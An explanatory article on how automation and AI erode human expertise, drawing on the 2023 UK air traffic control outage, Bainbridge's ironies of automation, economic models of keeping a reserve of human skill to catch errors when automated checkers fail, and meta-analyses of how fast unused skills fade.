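# Loss of Human Expertise Under AI: Skill Decay, Dependence on a Few Experts, and the Capacity to Oversee and Recover

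## How automation can leave a system depending on a few experts

When a machine takes over a task, the people who used to do it get less practice, and employers have less reason to teach it to newcomers. *Deskilling* is the loss of a skill because a tool now does the work that kept it in practice. *The AI Deskilling Paradox*, in Communications of the ACM, traces concern about deskilling to the factory machinery of the late nineteenth century. Artificial intelligence (AI) has now extended that concern to medicine, law and programming. Besides its effects on wages and jobs, deskilling matters when the machine fails or goes wrong without anyone noticing, because somebody then has to spot the error, do the work another way and fix the machine. If only one person can do that, that person is a *single point of failure*, the engineering term for a component whose loss stops the whole system.

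UK air traffic control came close to that position on 28 August 2023. The software that processes flight plans for UK airspace received a plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. The route included Devil's Lake, North Dakota, which shares the code DVL with Deauville in France. The software mistook one for the other, calculated that the flight would leave UK airspace before entering it, and shut down to avoid passing bad data to controllers. The backup received the same plan and also shut down, all within about 20 seconds, according to the *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* by the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), the UK regulator. Staff at NATS, the company that runs the service, could still enter plans by hand, but only about 60 an hour, compared with 800 an hour in busy periods.

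Repairing the software depended on a handful of people. NATS had a junior engineer on site and a more senior one on call. The senior engineer heard of the failure 34 minutes after it began and then had trouble logging in remotely, according to Grampian Online's *Engineer's password problem contributed to air traffic control failure*. BNN Bloomberg's *UK ATC outage last year was worsened by poor communication, report finds* says that the journey to the control centre took 90 minutes. It also says that NATS needed three hours to identify the right person to help with the repair, and that this engineer was unfamiliar with the fault message. NATS did not ask the manufacturer, Frequentis, for help until more than four hours after the failure, The Independent reported. Frequentis's engineers understood how the flight-plan software connected to the message system that fed it, and they used that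 knowledge to fix the fault. The failure disrupted travel for more than 700,000 passengers.

The failed software was not AI, and NATS lacked knowledge of how two systems fitted together rather than a skill its engineers had lost. The case shows what dependence on a few experts looks like once it exists. It is harder to establish whether handing work to AI increases that dependence, by letting skill lapse in the people who stay and by leaving fewer of them.

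### Bainbridge's argument

The best-known reason to expect automation to leave a system dependent on a few experts comes from *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about process plants and cockpits. Bainbridge describes a designer who considers human operators unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator does the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. In practice, the operator checks that the machine is working correctly and, when it is not, takes over or calls a more experienced colleague.

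Operators need practised skills to take over from an automated system. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly, in a few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and makes it oscillate. Fine timing fades without use, so an operator who has spent years monitoring may in effect be inexperienced again. Knowledge of the process fades too, because people recall best what they use often. Classroom teaching is a poor substitute for practice, since people develop this kind of knowledge by acting and seeing the result. Operators take over when something has already gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual.

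Monitoring an automated system is no easier. Vigilance experiments from around 1950 had found that even a motivated person cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. Designers therefore add alarms, but someone still has to notice when an alarm stops working. Bainbridge called the human monitor's task "impossible" for a deeper reason. Designers automate decisions because a machine can weigh more factors than a person, and do it faster, so the person cannot check those decisions as they happen. The person can only judge whether they look acceptable, using the same judgement that the designer had thought inadequate.

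The people watching the automated plants of 1983 had once run such plants by hand, and the new systems were, in her phrase, "riding on their skills". Later operators would never have had that experience, and calling the supervisor doesn't help much, because the supervisor is out of practice too. The ability to take over then rests with a group that only shrinks, so this last step extends the argument from individual memory to dependence on a few people.

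Bainbridge cited experiments on vigilance and control skill. She had none on the loss of skill from one generation of operators to the next, about which she expressed only "some concern". She also limited her argument to systems that seldom fail, cannot just be switched off, and still need people when they do fail. Operators who deal with frequent alarms stay in practice, and a process that can be stopped at low cost should simply be shut down. She called it perhaps the final irony that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on operator training.

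Nearly forty years later, an executive described something very like her last step. In May 2021 a ransomware attack led Colonial Pipeline, which carries about 45 percent of the fuel used on the US East Coast, to shut its line for days. In the US Senate's *Senate Hearing 117-429*, the company's chief executive, Joseph Blount, told senators that employees had run small portions of the line by hand. He said of the people who used to operate such infrastructure manually that "they are retiring or they are gone", and he credited the "last bit of that generation" with making the partial operation possible. His account is testimony and doesn't measure how much expertise had been lost. Blount also said that his operations team had expected repairing the computers to be quicker than running the whole line manually, so a larger manual crew might not have shortened the shutdown by much.

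### Four failures that look alike

A Finnish accounting case shows the difference between losing a skill and never acquiring it. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2018), in *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation*, studied an IT services firm that had for years used a specialised program to calculate the depreciation of its clients' assets, which Finnish tax rules make unusually complicated. In 2015 the firm replaced the program with a general accounting system that left most of this work to people. One accountant had done the work by hand before the program arrived but found that she had forgotten how, which is an example of deskilling. Her colleague had only ever done it with the program. This is an example of *never-skilling*, the failure to acquire a skill because a tool did the work from which a beginner would have learned it. Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues (2026),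 in *AI as Teammate*, a paper on medical training, make the same distinction and add "mis-skilling", which means learning a flawed skill that is mistaken for a sound one.

The two accountants needed different remedies. The one who had forgotten the work needed practice and had some memory to build on, while her colleague needed to be taught from the beginning by someone who knew it. Neither had been aware of a problem while the program ran. They could not tell the suppliers what the new system would have to do, because the old one had carried out steps they did not know existed.

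The case may not be typical. It rests on the recollections of three people who had worked with both systems, and nobody tested their skill before or after. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues also cite two studies with contrary findings. One, on business-planning software, found no deskilling. In the other, workers knew less about the task but more about the system, and performed well on that basis.

The remaining two failures can affect someone whose skill is intact. *Loss of situation awareness* means no longer knowing what is going on right now. Bainbridge noted that manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone called in suddenly has no time to do this. They need time, a good display or a briefing, and retraining won't help. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated aid's output and to miss what it fails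 to flag. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes a version of this among people who supervise AI agents, programs that carry out many steps on their own. It reports that users who are repeatedly asked to approve the next step stop looking closely at what they approve. The remedy is to arrange the work differently, for instance by having people form a view before they see the machine's answer.

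One way to tell the four problems apart is to take the tool away and allow plenty of time. Someone who had only lost track of events will catch up and perform well. Someone prone to automation bias will also perform well, because their errors appear only when the machine's answer is on the screen. Someone who is deskilled will struggle and then improve with practice, probably faster than a beginner. Someone who never learned the task will remain unable to do it until somebody teaches them.

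### Fewer people, each less practised

Each person's skill can fade while the number of skilled people falls, and the two losses multiply. Retirement drives much of the fall in numbers. Another Colonial chief executive, Szydlowski, told a committee that nearly one in five of the employees who operate the pipeline could retire within two years, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Colonial CEO describes workforce recruitment, retention challenges*. Automation can remove the work through which successors would have learned the job before the veterans left.

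Suppose an organisation has n qualified people and can reach each of them in an emergency with probability 0.8, independently of the others. The chance that it reaches none is 0.2ⁿ, so each person it loses makes that outcome five times as likely. With four people, it would find nobody in about one in 625 emergencies, compared with one in five with only one person.

If skills also fade, each person reached may have only an even chance of still being able to do the job. The chance that a given specialist can be reached and can do the job then falls from 0.8 to 0.4, and the formula becomes 1 − 0.6ⁿ. The table shows both cases and a third, in which ten organisations need help at once from the same n specialists, whose skills have not faded.

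| Qualified people (n) | One organisation, everyone in practice | One organisation, each person with an even chance of having lapsed | Each of ten organisations calling at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 99.8% | 87.0% | 32% |
| 3 | 99.2% | 78.4% | 24% |
| 2 | 96.0% | 64.0% | 16% |
| 1 | 80.0% | 40.0% | 8% |

The first departures barely reduce the chance of finding someone who can do the work, which is one reason an organisation may not notice them. Two people who still practise the skill also give a better chance than four who may have lost it. Even the middle column is optimistic, because it assumes that each person loses the skill independently. If one tool did everybody's work, they have probably lost it together. With an even chance that the whole group has lost the skill, four people give just under a 50 percent chance of finding someone who can do the work, and hiring a fifth from the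 same background barely raises it.

The last column drops a different assumption, that the experts are free when called. An organisation that calculates its own chance of getting help gets 99.8 percent and feels safe. But suppose ten organisations rely on the same AI service and list the same four specialists as their *fallback* (whatever does the work when the usual system is unavailable or wrong). When the service goes down, all ten need a specialist, but on average only about 3.2 specialists answer. If each specialist can help only one organisation at a time, each organisation's chance of prompt help is 32 percent, which none of them can work out from its own records.

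The ten callers are made up, but failures that hit many organisations on one day do occur. Hanna and Muldowney's *Why is Everything Breaking?* describes an outage in November 2026 that took out Microsoft's office software and, by their figure, kept 430 million workers in 70 countries from working for a day. That figure is probably closer to the number of people who depend on the software than to the number who sat idle. When a failure is shared, the supplier's repair restores the service for everyone. Scarce specialists matter most until then, because each organisation needs someone to do its own work, on its own cases, by hand.

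Organisations can sometimes call on former employees. When ransomware locked the computers of the aluminium company Norsk Hydro in March 2019, retired employees who knew the old paper system volunteered to return and keep plants running, according to *Hackers hit Norsk Hydro with ransomware. The company responded with transparency* (Briggs, 2019), published by Microsoft, which had helped with the recovery. In 2026, after automated quality systems had fallen short of its expectations, Ford put 350 veteran engineers, some of them former employees, back on quality work, according to *The Work AI Handed Back* (Illingworth, 2026). Human Resources Director's *Ford's 'gray beard' rehire is a warning shot for AI-first workforces* (2026) describes the same decision. Ford's case involves AI directly, but it shows a tool falling short and does not show that the remaining staff had lost any skill. Both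 companies relied on people trained before the automation, who can help only while they are alive, willing and reasonably in practice.

### What oversight and recovery ask of a person

Oversight means noticing when a running system has gone wrong and stopping or correcting it. Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing an AI agent requires judging each decision as an expert in the task would, foreseeing side effects, and keeping the agent's goal, plan and earlier actions in mind, while material arrives faster than anyone can properly read it. Under the European Union's AI Act, overseers of high-risk systems are expected to interpret outputs, stay alert to automation bias and override the machine where necessary. Mitchell and colleagues object that such rules barely address whether a person can realistically do all this at every decision. Their position paper relies on studies of older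 automation for much of its case.

Recovery begins once a failure is discovered. Someone has to find the cause, keep essential work going by other means, and restore the system, usually under time pressure. Recovery also depends on practical details, such as whether that person is near the building and has a working password.

A person may be good at overseeing an automated system but unable to recover from its failure, or the reverse. The NATS software failed visibly, as Bainbridge had said automatic systems should, so nobody needed to detect the failure and all the difficulty lay in recovery. At the accounting firm, the new system kept running with one adjustment missing, and by the time the accountants noticed that the balance sheet did not match, two years of entries lacked it. That was a failure of oversight by people who did not know what to look for. The firm ended up buying advice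 on its hardest cases from the company that had sold it the old program, much as NATS had to turn to Frequentis.

Relying on the manufacturer can be a reasonable choice. NATS told the CAA's panel that a manual fallback with 80 percent of the software's capacity would require about 200 more staff and £10.75 million a year, and would cause more typing errors. The panel agreed that the fallback was not justified on cost or safety grounds. No safety incident had resulted directly from the failure, because NATS cut traffic to what its staff could handle. But an organisation that decides against a large manual staff depends on quick repairs, and therefore on the few people who can make them.

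### Evidence that would show the problem is real

Years of smooth operation don't show whether people have kept their skills. The accountants' reports satisfied the tax office until the program was gone. Jacob Sherson, who directs the Center for Hybrid Intelligence at Aarhus University, told Communications of the ACM that deskilling "will be visible only in hindsight". Asking people about their skills reveals little, since they may not know what they have lost, and employers have a reputation to protect. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023), a longer study of the same accounting firm, reports that the researchers found the problem by accident while asking about automation in general. Published cases therefore tend to come from places where something went visibly wrong.

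The most direct evidence of skill loss comes from testing how well people do a task without the tool, before and after a period of using it, and comparing them with people who never had it. Workplaces that temporarily lose a tool can provide rougher evidence, as in the study of endoscopists who found precancerous lesions in 22.4 percent of colonoscopies without AI, down from 28.4 percent before AI was introduced. Detecting never-skilling requires comparing beginners who learned with the tool to beginners who learned without it, because people who never had a skill would show no decline in a before-and-after test.

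Dependence on a few people requires a different kind of evidence. Researchers can count the people who can do the work, as software engineers do with the "truck factor", the smallest number of departures that would leave a project without anyone who understands most of it. Records of outages and drills show who responded, how long they took and whether the fallback worked. Hiring data can show whether employers have stopped hiring the beginners who would become the next experts, although hiring may fall for other reasons. Formal models can show that a sensible employer might let skills decline, but not that any employer has done so.

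No single result shows every step from automation to lost skill to a system that depends on a few experts. A drop in doctors' unaided performance does not mean that a hospital would fail without its AI, and a project that only two people understand may have become that way without automation. Losing a skill also does not always matter. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues wondered what the accountants' recovered knowledge was worth if the work was going to be automated again. The danger is real only if somebody will need the lost skill when the machine fails, and too few people still have it or can relearn it in time.

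## Why better AI can lead an organisation to keep less human skill

In *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, Gan and Gan (2026) show why an organisation might let its people's skill decline even if it expects to need them when a machine fails, foresees the loss and bears all the harm itself. Li Gan is an economist at Texas A&M University, and Eric Gan works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Their mathematical model, which uses illustrative numbers, describes a team that reviews changes to an important piece of software with the help of an automated checker. The checker works for long stretches between outages, and the team must catch faulty changes whether or not it is working. Each period, the organisation decides how much routine reviewing to leave to people as practice and how much training to pay for.

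### Measuring the ability to spot errors

A reviewer who rejects every change will catch every fault, so a detection rate means little without the rate of false alarms. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study judgements made on uncertain evidence, combines the two in a sensitivity index called d′ ("d-prime"). Suppose each change leaves the reviewer with some level of suspicion. For sound changes, these levels form a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of one. For faulty changes, they form an identical curve centred on d′. The reviewer rejects anything above a threshold. A threshold of 1.645 wrongly rejects 5 percent of sound changes, and it catches this share of the faulty ones:

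detection = Φ(d′ − 1.645)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution (bell curve) that lies below x. If d′ is zero, the reviewer cannot tell good from bad and catches 5 percent of faults, the same as the false-alarm rate. The reviewer catches 50 percent of faults at a d′ of 1.645 and 95 percent at 3.29.

Independent pieces of evidence add up in the square of d′. For example, averaging four independent readings of the same thing halves the scatter, which doubles d′ and quadruples d′². Gan and Gan can therefore write the team's performance as a sum:

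d′² = 0.25 + human capability + the checker's contribution

The 0.25 represents what people can do without training in this task. On its own, it gives a d′ of 0.5, at which people catch 12.6 percent of faults. Human capability is what practice and training add to the 0.25. The checker adds 2.25, 6.25 or 16, depending on how good it is, and nothing during an outage.

### A better checker and a weaker reserve

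The table compares three organisations that differ only in their checker. Each has just had a long spell without an outage.

| Checker's contribution to d′² | Share of routine work kept for practice | Human capability kept | Detection while the checker works | Detection when it first fails | Detection ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.25 | 100% | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| 6.25 | 31% | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
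| 16 | 0% | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

Readers can check these detection rates with a calculator, using the formula Φ(d′ − 1.645). With the best checker, d′² is 0.25 + 0.48 + 16 = 16.73, so d′ is 4.09 and the detection rate is Φ(2.445), or 99.3 percent. When that checker fails, d′² loses the 16 and falls to 0.73, so d′ is 0.854 and the rate is Φ(−0.791), or 21.5 percent. With the weakest checker, d′² is 7.62 when it works and 5.37 when it fails, which gives rates of 86.8 percent and, allowing for rounding, 75.0 percent.

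The organisation with the best tool misses 0.7 percent of faults on a normal day and 78.5 percent on the first day of an outage. People who have never trained for the task would miss 87.4 percent, which is not much worse. Performance is worst at the start, because the organisation begins rebuilding skill at once. It then detects 36.2 percent of faults after one period and 62.6 percent after five. After ten periods, its detection rate is only about 6 points below that of the organisation with the weakest checker.

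### Why the organisation lets the skill go

In this model, the organisation keeps little human skill because extra skill hardly improves results while a very good checker is working. It is not being complacent or making a mistake, since it knows how fast skill fades and how often outages occur, and it bears the loss from every missed error.

Suppose the organisation with the best checker added one unit of human capability to its 0.48. While the checker works, detection would rise from 99.28 to 99.49 percent, a gain of about 0.2 points. With the weakest checker, the same addition would raise detection by about 10 points. During an outage, it would raise detection from 21.5 to 37 percent in either organisation, but in Gan and Gan's illustration an outage follows a working period only 3 percent of the time. For the organisation with the best checker, the expected gain in the next period is therefore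 about 0.7 points, and 15 percent of any capability fades each period. That gain is too small to justify keeping routine reviewing in human hands, which costs more than the first hours of training. The organisation therefore drops practice altogether and keeps a little training.

The value of skill depends on how long each outage lasts as well as on total downtime. In the illustration, the checker is down 20 percent of the time, in outages that last about eight periods on average. With the middle checker, a first unit of capability is worth 1.98 while the checker works and 4.38 once it has failed. If each period instead had an independent 20 percent chance of an outage, that unit would be worth 2.46 whether or not the checker was working. The organisation therefore has least reason to invest in skill during a long spell without outages, and average uptime is a poor guide to how ready its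 staff are.

The reserve shrinks further when other people bear part of the damage, as customers or the public often do. Gan and Gan consider an organisation with the middle checker that bears only 30 percent of the harm from missed errors. It keeps 0.57 units of capability instead of 2.46, and its detection rate at the start of an outage is 23 percent instead of 50. The difference is much smaller in normal operation, where the same formula gives about 84 percent instead of 91, so someone judging the organisation by its everyday results would see only a small part of the problem. An organisation that bears less than 3.4 percent of the harm never invests in skill.

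Making organisations pay for the damage they cause would correct this second problem. It would not correct the first, because the 21.5 percent in the table is for an organisation that already pays for all the damage it causes.

### How much skill to hold before a failure

Some organisations want a guarantee, such as catching at least half of all faults even during an outage. They need to know how much skill to keep before an outage, because training that starts when the checker fails takes time to help.

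Let q be the share of capability that survives each period without practice, and let L be the number of periods before new training starts to help. Skill that begins at K falls to qK after one period and q²K after two. New training first counts in period L, so the organisation must get through the periods numbered 0 to L − 1 on what it already has. Capability is lowest in the last of these, at q^(L−1) × K. Requiring that to meet the standard, and dividing both sides by q^(L−1), gives the reserve rule:

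starting stock ≥ required capability × q^−(L−1)

In Gan and Gan's example, the required capability is 1, 90 percent survives each period, and training takes four periods to help. An organisation that starts with exactly 1 meets the standard in the first period, then falls to 0.90, 0.81 and 0.729 over the next three. To have 1 in the fourth period, it must start with 1 ÷ 0.729, or about 1.372. The buffer grows quickly with the delay. If training took ten periods to help, the organisation would have to start with about 2.58.

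The same rule applies to the middle organisation in the table, which has exactly the 2.46 units needed for 50 percent detection. It needs no buffer in that example because training takes effect after one period. If training took four periods instead, and 15 percent of skill faded each period, detection would fall to about 38 percent before training took effect. To keep detection at 50 percent or above throughout, the organisation would need to start with 4.0 units.

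Training already under way reduces the buffer an organisation needs. If 10 percent of skill fades each period and the required level is 1, trainees who add 0.1 each period replace exactly what is lost, so a starting stock of 1 is enough. The required stock is also lower if manual checking during the outage keeps people sharp, or if the outage ends before the training delay does. Under the rule, a plan to retrain does not count as existing skill. The rule applies whatever caused the shortage, so an organisation can use it without first proving that AI weakened its staff. The organisation does need a realistic figure for time to competence, which is how long a new or lapsed person takes to reach the required standard.

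### How far the result depends on its assumptions

The organisation with the best checker does better overall, even though it keeps less human skill in reserve. When all three organisations start with the same skill, Gan and Gan put the cost of errors and upkeep per period at 1.835 with the weakest checker, 1.203 with the middle one and 0.701 with the best. Over a long run that includes outages, the organisation with the best checker misses 8.8 percent of errors, compared with 15.0 percent for the one with the weakest. Choosing a worse tool to keep people sharp would therefore let more errors through overall. The organisation with the best checker does worse only during outages, when it misses 41.3 percent of errors, compared with 23.0 percent for the one with the weakest.

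That comparison assumes that errors arrive at the same rate whether or not the checker is working. Errors may be more frequent during outages, because a botched system change can both disable the checker and introduce faults. If the organisations kept the same skill as before, the advantage of the best checker would disappear once errors were about 2.7 times as frequent during outages as at other times. The comparison also treats every missed error as equally harmful. If errors do more damage during outages, the averages understate how much the weak reserve matters.

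A more basic assumption is that a better checker makes human skill less useful while the checker is working. Some tools make skill more useful instead. A more detailed scan, for instance, may help a specialist more than a beginner. In this detection model, skill and the checker substitute for each other whenever the organisation accepts a false-alarm rate above about 2.3 percent. Under stricter limits they can reinforce each other, but only where fewer than half of faults are detected. Most faults then fall below the threshold for rejection, and more evidence from either people or the checker lifts many of them over it. Even under these limits, a better checker reduces investment in people if the checker, helped only by untrained staff, already catches at least half the errors.

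The sum for d′² also assumes that people and the checker make independent mistakes. If both rely on the same faulty reference document, the sum overstates how well they do together. Gan and Gan suggest testing the same people with and without the tool. If the tool adds more to the d′² of skilled people than of unskilled people, the tool and skill are complements and the prediction may fail. Such tests need many cases. With 100 faulty and 100 sound cases, the standard error of d′² is about 0.8, which is larger than the 0.37 that the middle organisation would lose in a period without practice.

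Instead of holding more skill, organisations can cope with an outage by postponing decisions, using a second checker or accepting more false alarms. If the organisation with the best checker raised its false-alarm rate from 5 to 20 percent during an outage, its initial detection would rise from 21.5 to 50.6 percent with no extra training. More sound work would be held up for a second look, which may be acceptable for a few days. A regulator could instead set a minimum amount of practice, as US rules do for reactor operators, or a minimum detection rate. Setting that rate at one half would add about 15 percent to this organisation's costs.

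### Capability and reliability

*Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) separates two ways in which AI can be better. *Capability* is how good the system's output is when it works, and *reliability* is how often it works. A coding assistant that writes excellent code but is unavailable one day in ten is more capable but less reliable than one that writes mediocre code without interruption.

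In Singh and colleagues' model, a firm chooses how much to involve a worker in a task that AI does better. This *engagement* ranges from 0 to 1. It lowers output today because the worker is less productive than the AI. But when the AI fails, the worker must do the job alone, so the firm has a reason to maintain the worker's skill. Workers lose skill when they leave the task to a working AI and gain it by staying involved. The model assumes that workers learn most from a mixture of working beside a functioning system and handling its failures. If the AI fails with probability π, learning is proportional to π(1 − π), so it is greatest when the AI fails half the time and zero when the AI always or never fails.

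Setting the gains equal to the losses gives the engagement that keeps skill constant:

γ ÷ (φπ + γ)

where φ is the speed of learning and γ the speed of forgetting. One of the paper's numerical examples uses 0.5 for φ and 0.3 for γ. At those values, a worker whose AI fails 45 percent of the time must stay engaged in 57 percent of the work to hold steady. If the AI fails 10 percent of the time, the figure is 86 percent, and at 1 percent it is 98 percent. *The Institutional Window* (2026) applies the same equation to particular occupations. It estimates that radiologists would have to read more than nine cases in ten without decisive help from the machine to keep their unaided reading skill. At that point the hospital would be giving up most of the labour the AI was supposed to save.

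Much of this depends on whether people learn by checking machine output that turns out to be correct. If they learned as much from that as from handling failures, the share needed to maintain skill would be γ ÷ (φ + γ), or 37.5 percent in the example, however reliable the AI became. *The Institutional Window* concludes from research on automation bias that such checking probably teaches little. People who only glance at an answer before accepting it get little practice, but they might learn more if the workflow made them reach their own answer first.

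A firm's choice depends on whether its workers can leave. If they cannot, engagement falls steadily as the AI becomes more reliable, because the firm expects to need its fallback less often. Greater future capability has no effect, because a worker's skill affects later output only when the AI is down, however well it performs at other times. Such a firm concentrates practice on its least skilled workers, who have the most to learn and are cheapest to bring up to a useful standard, and stops once they are good enough to take over.

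### When workers can leave

Singh and colleagues then let workers choose between two firms that pay the same market wage, so each firm attracts people by offering work that builds valuable skills. This gives the firms a second reason to keep workers engaged, one that favours different workers from the first. Workers who are nearly as good as the AI reduce output only slightly when they take part. Their extra skill is also worth more in the labour market, because pay in the model rises faster at higher levels of skill. Firms competing for staff can therefore end up giving the most practice to the most skilled of the workers who are still below the AI's level, and little or none to beginners. This is a problem for an organisation worried about depending on a few experts, because the beginners would have to replace those experts.

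Mobility also changes the effect of better AI. Greater capability raises engagement, because workers can learn more from a stronger system, which makes the job more attractive. Greater reliability can raise or lower engagement. In one numerical example, engagement peaks when the AI fails about half the time. Workers learn less from engagement when failures are rarer than that, so it attracts them less, while more frequent failures leave the firm earning too little from each worker for engagement to be profitable.

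Few firms would rely on a system that failed half the time. In this example, once AI is reliable enough for organisations to call it dependable, further gains in reliability reduce engagement. The peak in engagement also depends on the assumption that people need to learn from both working and failing AI. When Singh and colleagues assumed instead that workers learn from only one of the two, the peak weakened or disappeared.

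A firm that trains someone in portable skills may also lose that person to a competitor, a problem economists have recognised since Gary Becker's 1962 work on training. When workers give little weight to how much skill a job builds, firms in the model invest less in skill than a firm whose staff cannot leave. In another example, two identical firms end up in different roles, one keeping its workers fully engaged and the other not engaging them at all. The second firm hires workers the first has trained and earns 7.732 per worker, compared with the first firm's 7.465. An industry could therefore have plenty of skilled people while some firms do nothing to train them.

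The model assumes that anyone at or above the AI's level keeps their skill without effort, so it can't show whether the best experts decline. That assumption stops applying to them once the AI overtakes them.

### The augmentation trap

A skill may be worth keeping even if the AI never fails, because people often need it to use the AI well. *The Augmentation Trap* (Caosun and Aral, 2026) models this case. In the model, a worker hands a share u of the work to AI, and their skill gradually settles at their full potential multiplied by 1 − u. Someone who hands over half the work ends up with half the skill they could have had. Part of the AI's value is the same for every user, and the rest grows with the user's skill.

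The simplest version is a tool that benefits novices and experts equally. On the scale the paper uses for this case, output is S + αu − u², where S is skill, α is the fixed boost from the tool, and u is the share of work delegated. The last term reflects that people delegate the easiest tasks first. Suppose full skill and α are both 1, skill adjusts at a rate of 0.3 a year, and the worker discounts the future at 10 percent a year. The worker then does best by handing over 12.5 percent of the work. Output rises at once from 1 to about 1.11, then declines as skill fades, falling below its original level after about seven years and settling at 0.98.

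Caosun and Aral call this lower resting point *steady-state loss*. A worker who chose it still comes out ahead, because the early gains outweigh the later losses. Suppose instead that a manager who expects to stay three years makes the decision. The manager puts less weight on the worker's future skill and hands about 26 percent of the work to AI. Output eventually settles about 7 percent below where it began. At the worker's own discount rate, this is slightly worse than never having had the tool. Caosun and Aral call this the *augmentation trap*, in which AI leaves the worker worse off over a lifetime because somebody else decided how much to use it. The lifetime loss can be small, and in this example it is only about a third of one percent.

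The same conflict arises with tools that reward expertise. In the paper's example, a manager with a three-year horizon sets usage at 0.26, while a worker planning a ten-year career would choose 0.14. The worker's skill settles at 0.75 under the manager's choice and 0.86 under the worker's own. But tools that strongly reward expertise also help stabilise skill, because people who lose it get less out of the tool, use it less and recover some of what they lost. With tools that mainly help weaker workers, beginners can come to rely on the tool, learn less and then rely on it more, in some cases until they have no skill left, while experienced colleagues barely use it and keep improving. Caosun and Aral place experienced doctors with diagnostic AI among those who gain in the long run, and entry-level financial analysts who draft with AI among those who lose. These examples illustrate the model's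 categories, and nobody measured the outcomes.

Workers who control their own AI use cannot fall into the augmentation trap, because they could choose not to use the tool. Gan and Gan's result does not depend on a conflict of interest between workers and whoever controls their AI use. The closest case in their paper is the organisation that bears only 30 percent of the harm. Giving workers more say over how they use AI would therefore address the augmentation trap, but it would not persuade an organisation with an excellent checker to keep a larger reserve.

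*The Capability Transfer* (2026) describes the same trap at the level of the organisation, where the manager decides and the whole organisation bears the loss. The manager's accounts show the wages saved by using AI, but the organisation's reduced ability to adapt is not recorded anywhere. In the paper's calculations for organisations without apprenticeships, the saving is more than ten times the measurable part of the loss, at the manager's discount rate. Better forecasting by the manager would not help much, because the available figures already favour cutting the wage bill.

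### The contracting paradox

Even a reviewer who has kept every skill may stop looking carefully when the AI is nearly always right. As the AI improves, employers have to pay people more to stay vigilant, a problem that Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School call the *human-AI contracting paradox*. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a rational employer may respond by delaying its use of the AI, by relying on it entirely and accepting some failures, or by choosing a less reliable system that keeps people alert.

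Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove a more general version in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. An employer cannot see how hard reviewers try and pays them according to whether the final answers are correct. Suppose the AI is wrong with probability p, and a reviewer who makes effort e, from 0 to 1, catches a share e of its errors at a personal cost of e²/2. Effort matters only when the AI is wrong, so with a bonus of R for each correct answer, extra effort raises the reviewer's expected bonus at a rate of Rp, and the reviewer chooses e = Rp. To get an effort of 0.5, the employer must offer a bonus of 5 per task if the AI errs 10 percent of the time, 50 if it errs 1 percent of the time, and 500 if it errs 0.1 percent of the time. That effort costs the reviewer only 0.125, and the employer pays almost all of the bonus money for answers the AI got right without the reviewer.

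Yin and colleagues show that any bonus based only on accuracy, however elaborate, must grow without limit as AI errors become rarer, although it may grow more slowly than in this example. Their proof assumes that reviewers care only about pay and effort, and that the employer cannot fine them for mistakes. In a real workplace, professional pride, fear of dismissal or checks on who opened the file could also motivate reviewers. The Wharton article says professional norms alone are not enough, but it offers no measurements.

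Yin and colleagues propose that the employer plant errors in a small, random share of the AI's answers and pay the reviewer a bonus for each one corrected. If 5 percent of tasks contain a planted error and the bonus is 10, the reviewer again chooses an effort of 0.5. The expected cost is now 0.25 per task, however rarely the AI makes mistakes of its own. The scheme works only if reviewers cannot tell planted errors from natural ones and the employer knows the right answers to the tasks with planted errors.

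The contracting paradox concerns effort; in this model, reviewers never lose their skill. In practice, low effort and skill loss may reinforce each other, since a reviewer who stops looking closely also stops practising. Planted errors would then be less effective. If skill loss halved the number of errors caught per unit of effort, the reviewer would put in half as much effort for the same bonus and catch a quarter as many of the AI's mistakes as before.

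## Experiments that test people after AI help is removed

The rates of skill loss in Gan and Gan's examples are illustrative. Since the early twentieth century, though, psychologists have measured how fast real skills fade, and those measurements give a baseline for judging experiments that remove AI help.

### How fast unused skills fade

The best-known figures come from a 1998 meta-analysis by Arthur and colleagues, which statistically pooled earlier studies. It covers 178 comparisons between people's performance at the end of training and their performance after a gap. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023) reports those results and repeats the analysis on studies from the same era, keeping only skills with a physical component. The table shows the change in performance in standard deviations. At −1, the average person after the gap performs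 about as well as someone who ranked 16th from the bottom out of 100 at the end of training.

| Time without using the skill | All skills (1998 analysis) | Physical skills, accuracy only |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 days | −1.01 | −0.13 |
| 8 to 14 days | −1.52 | −0.75 |
| 15 to 28 days | −0.93 | −0.66 |
| 29 to 90 days | −0.65 | −0.71 |
| 91 to 180 days | −1.39 | −0.18 |
| 181 to 365 days | −1.03 | −1.12 |
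| Over a year | −1.27 | −2.51 |

In the 1998 analysis, the first row leaves out gaps of less than a day, which caused no measurable loss. Both columns show a large loss after six months, but neither falls steadily, because each row pools different studies of different tasks. Some rows also rest on very little data, such as the −0.18, which comes from two comparisons with 61 people in total. A separate meta-analysis of workplace-relevant training, *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, found an average loss of only 0.38 and no clear linear relationship between the loss and the length of the gap.

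Newer research gives a steadier estimate for physical skills. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), the version of Tatel's analysis published in Psychological Bulletin, pools 1,344 results from 457 reports. With each month of disuse, accuracy fell by a further 0.08 standard deviations and speed by 0.06. People lost half of their training gains in accuracy after about 6.5 months and in speed after about 13 months, so someone out of practice might still work at close to the old pace while making more mistakes. The long-term figures are the least certain because, of the 493 periods of disuse in Tatel's main dataset, nearly half were shorter than a week and only 14 were longer than a year.

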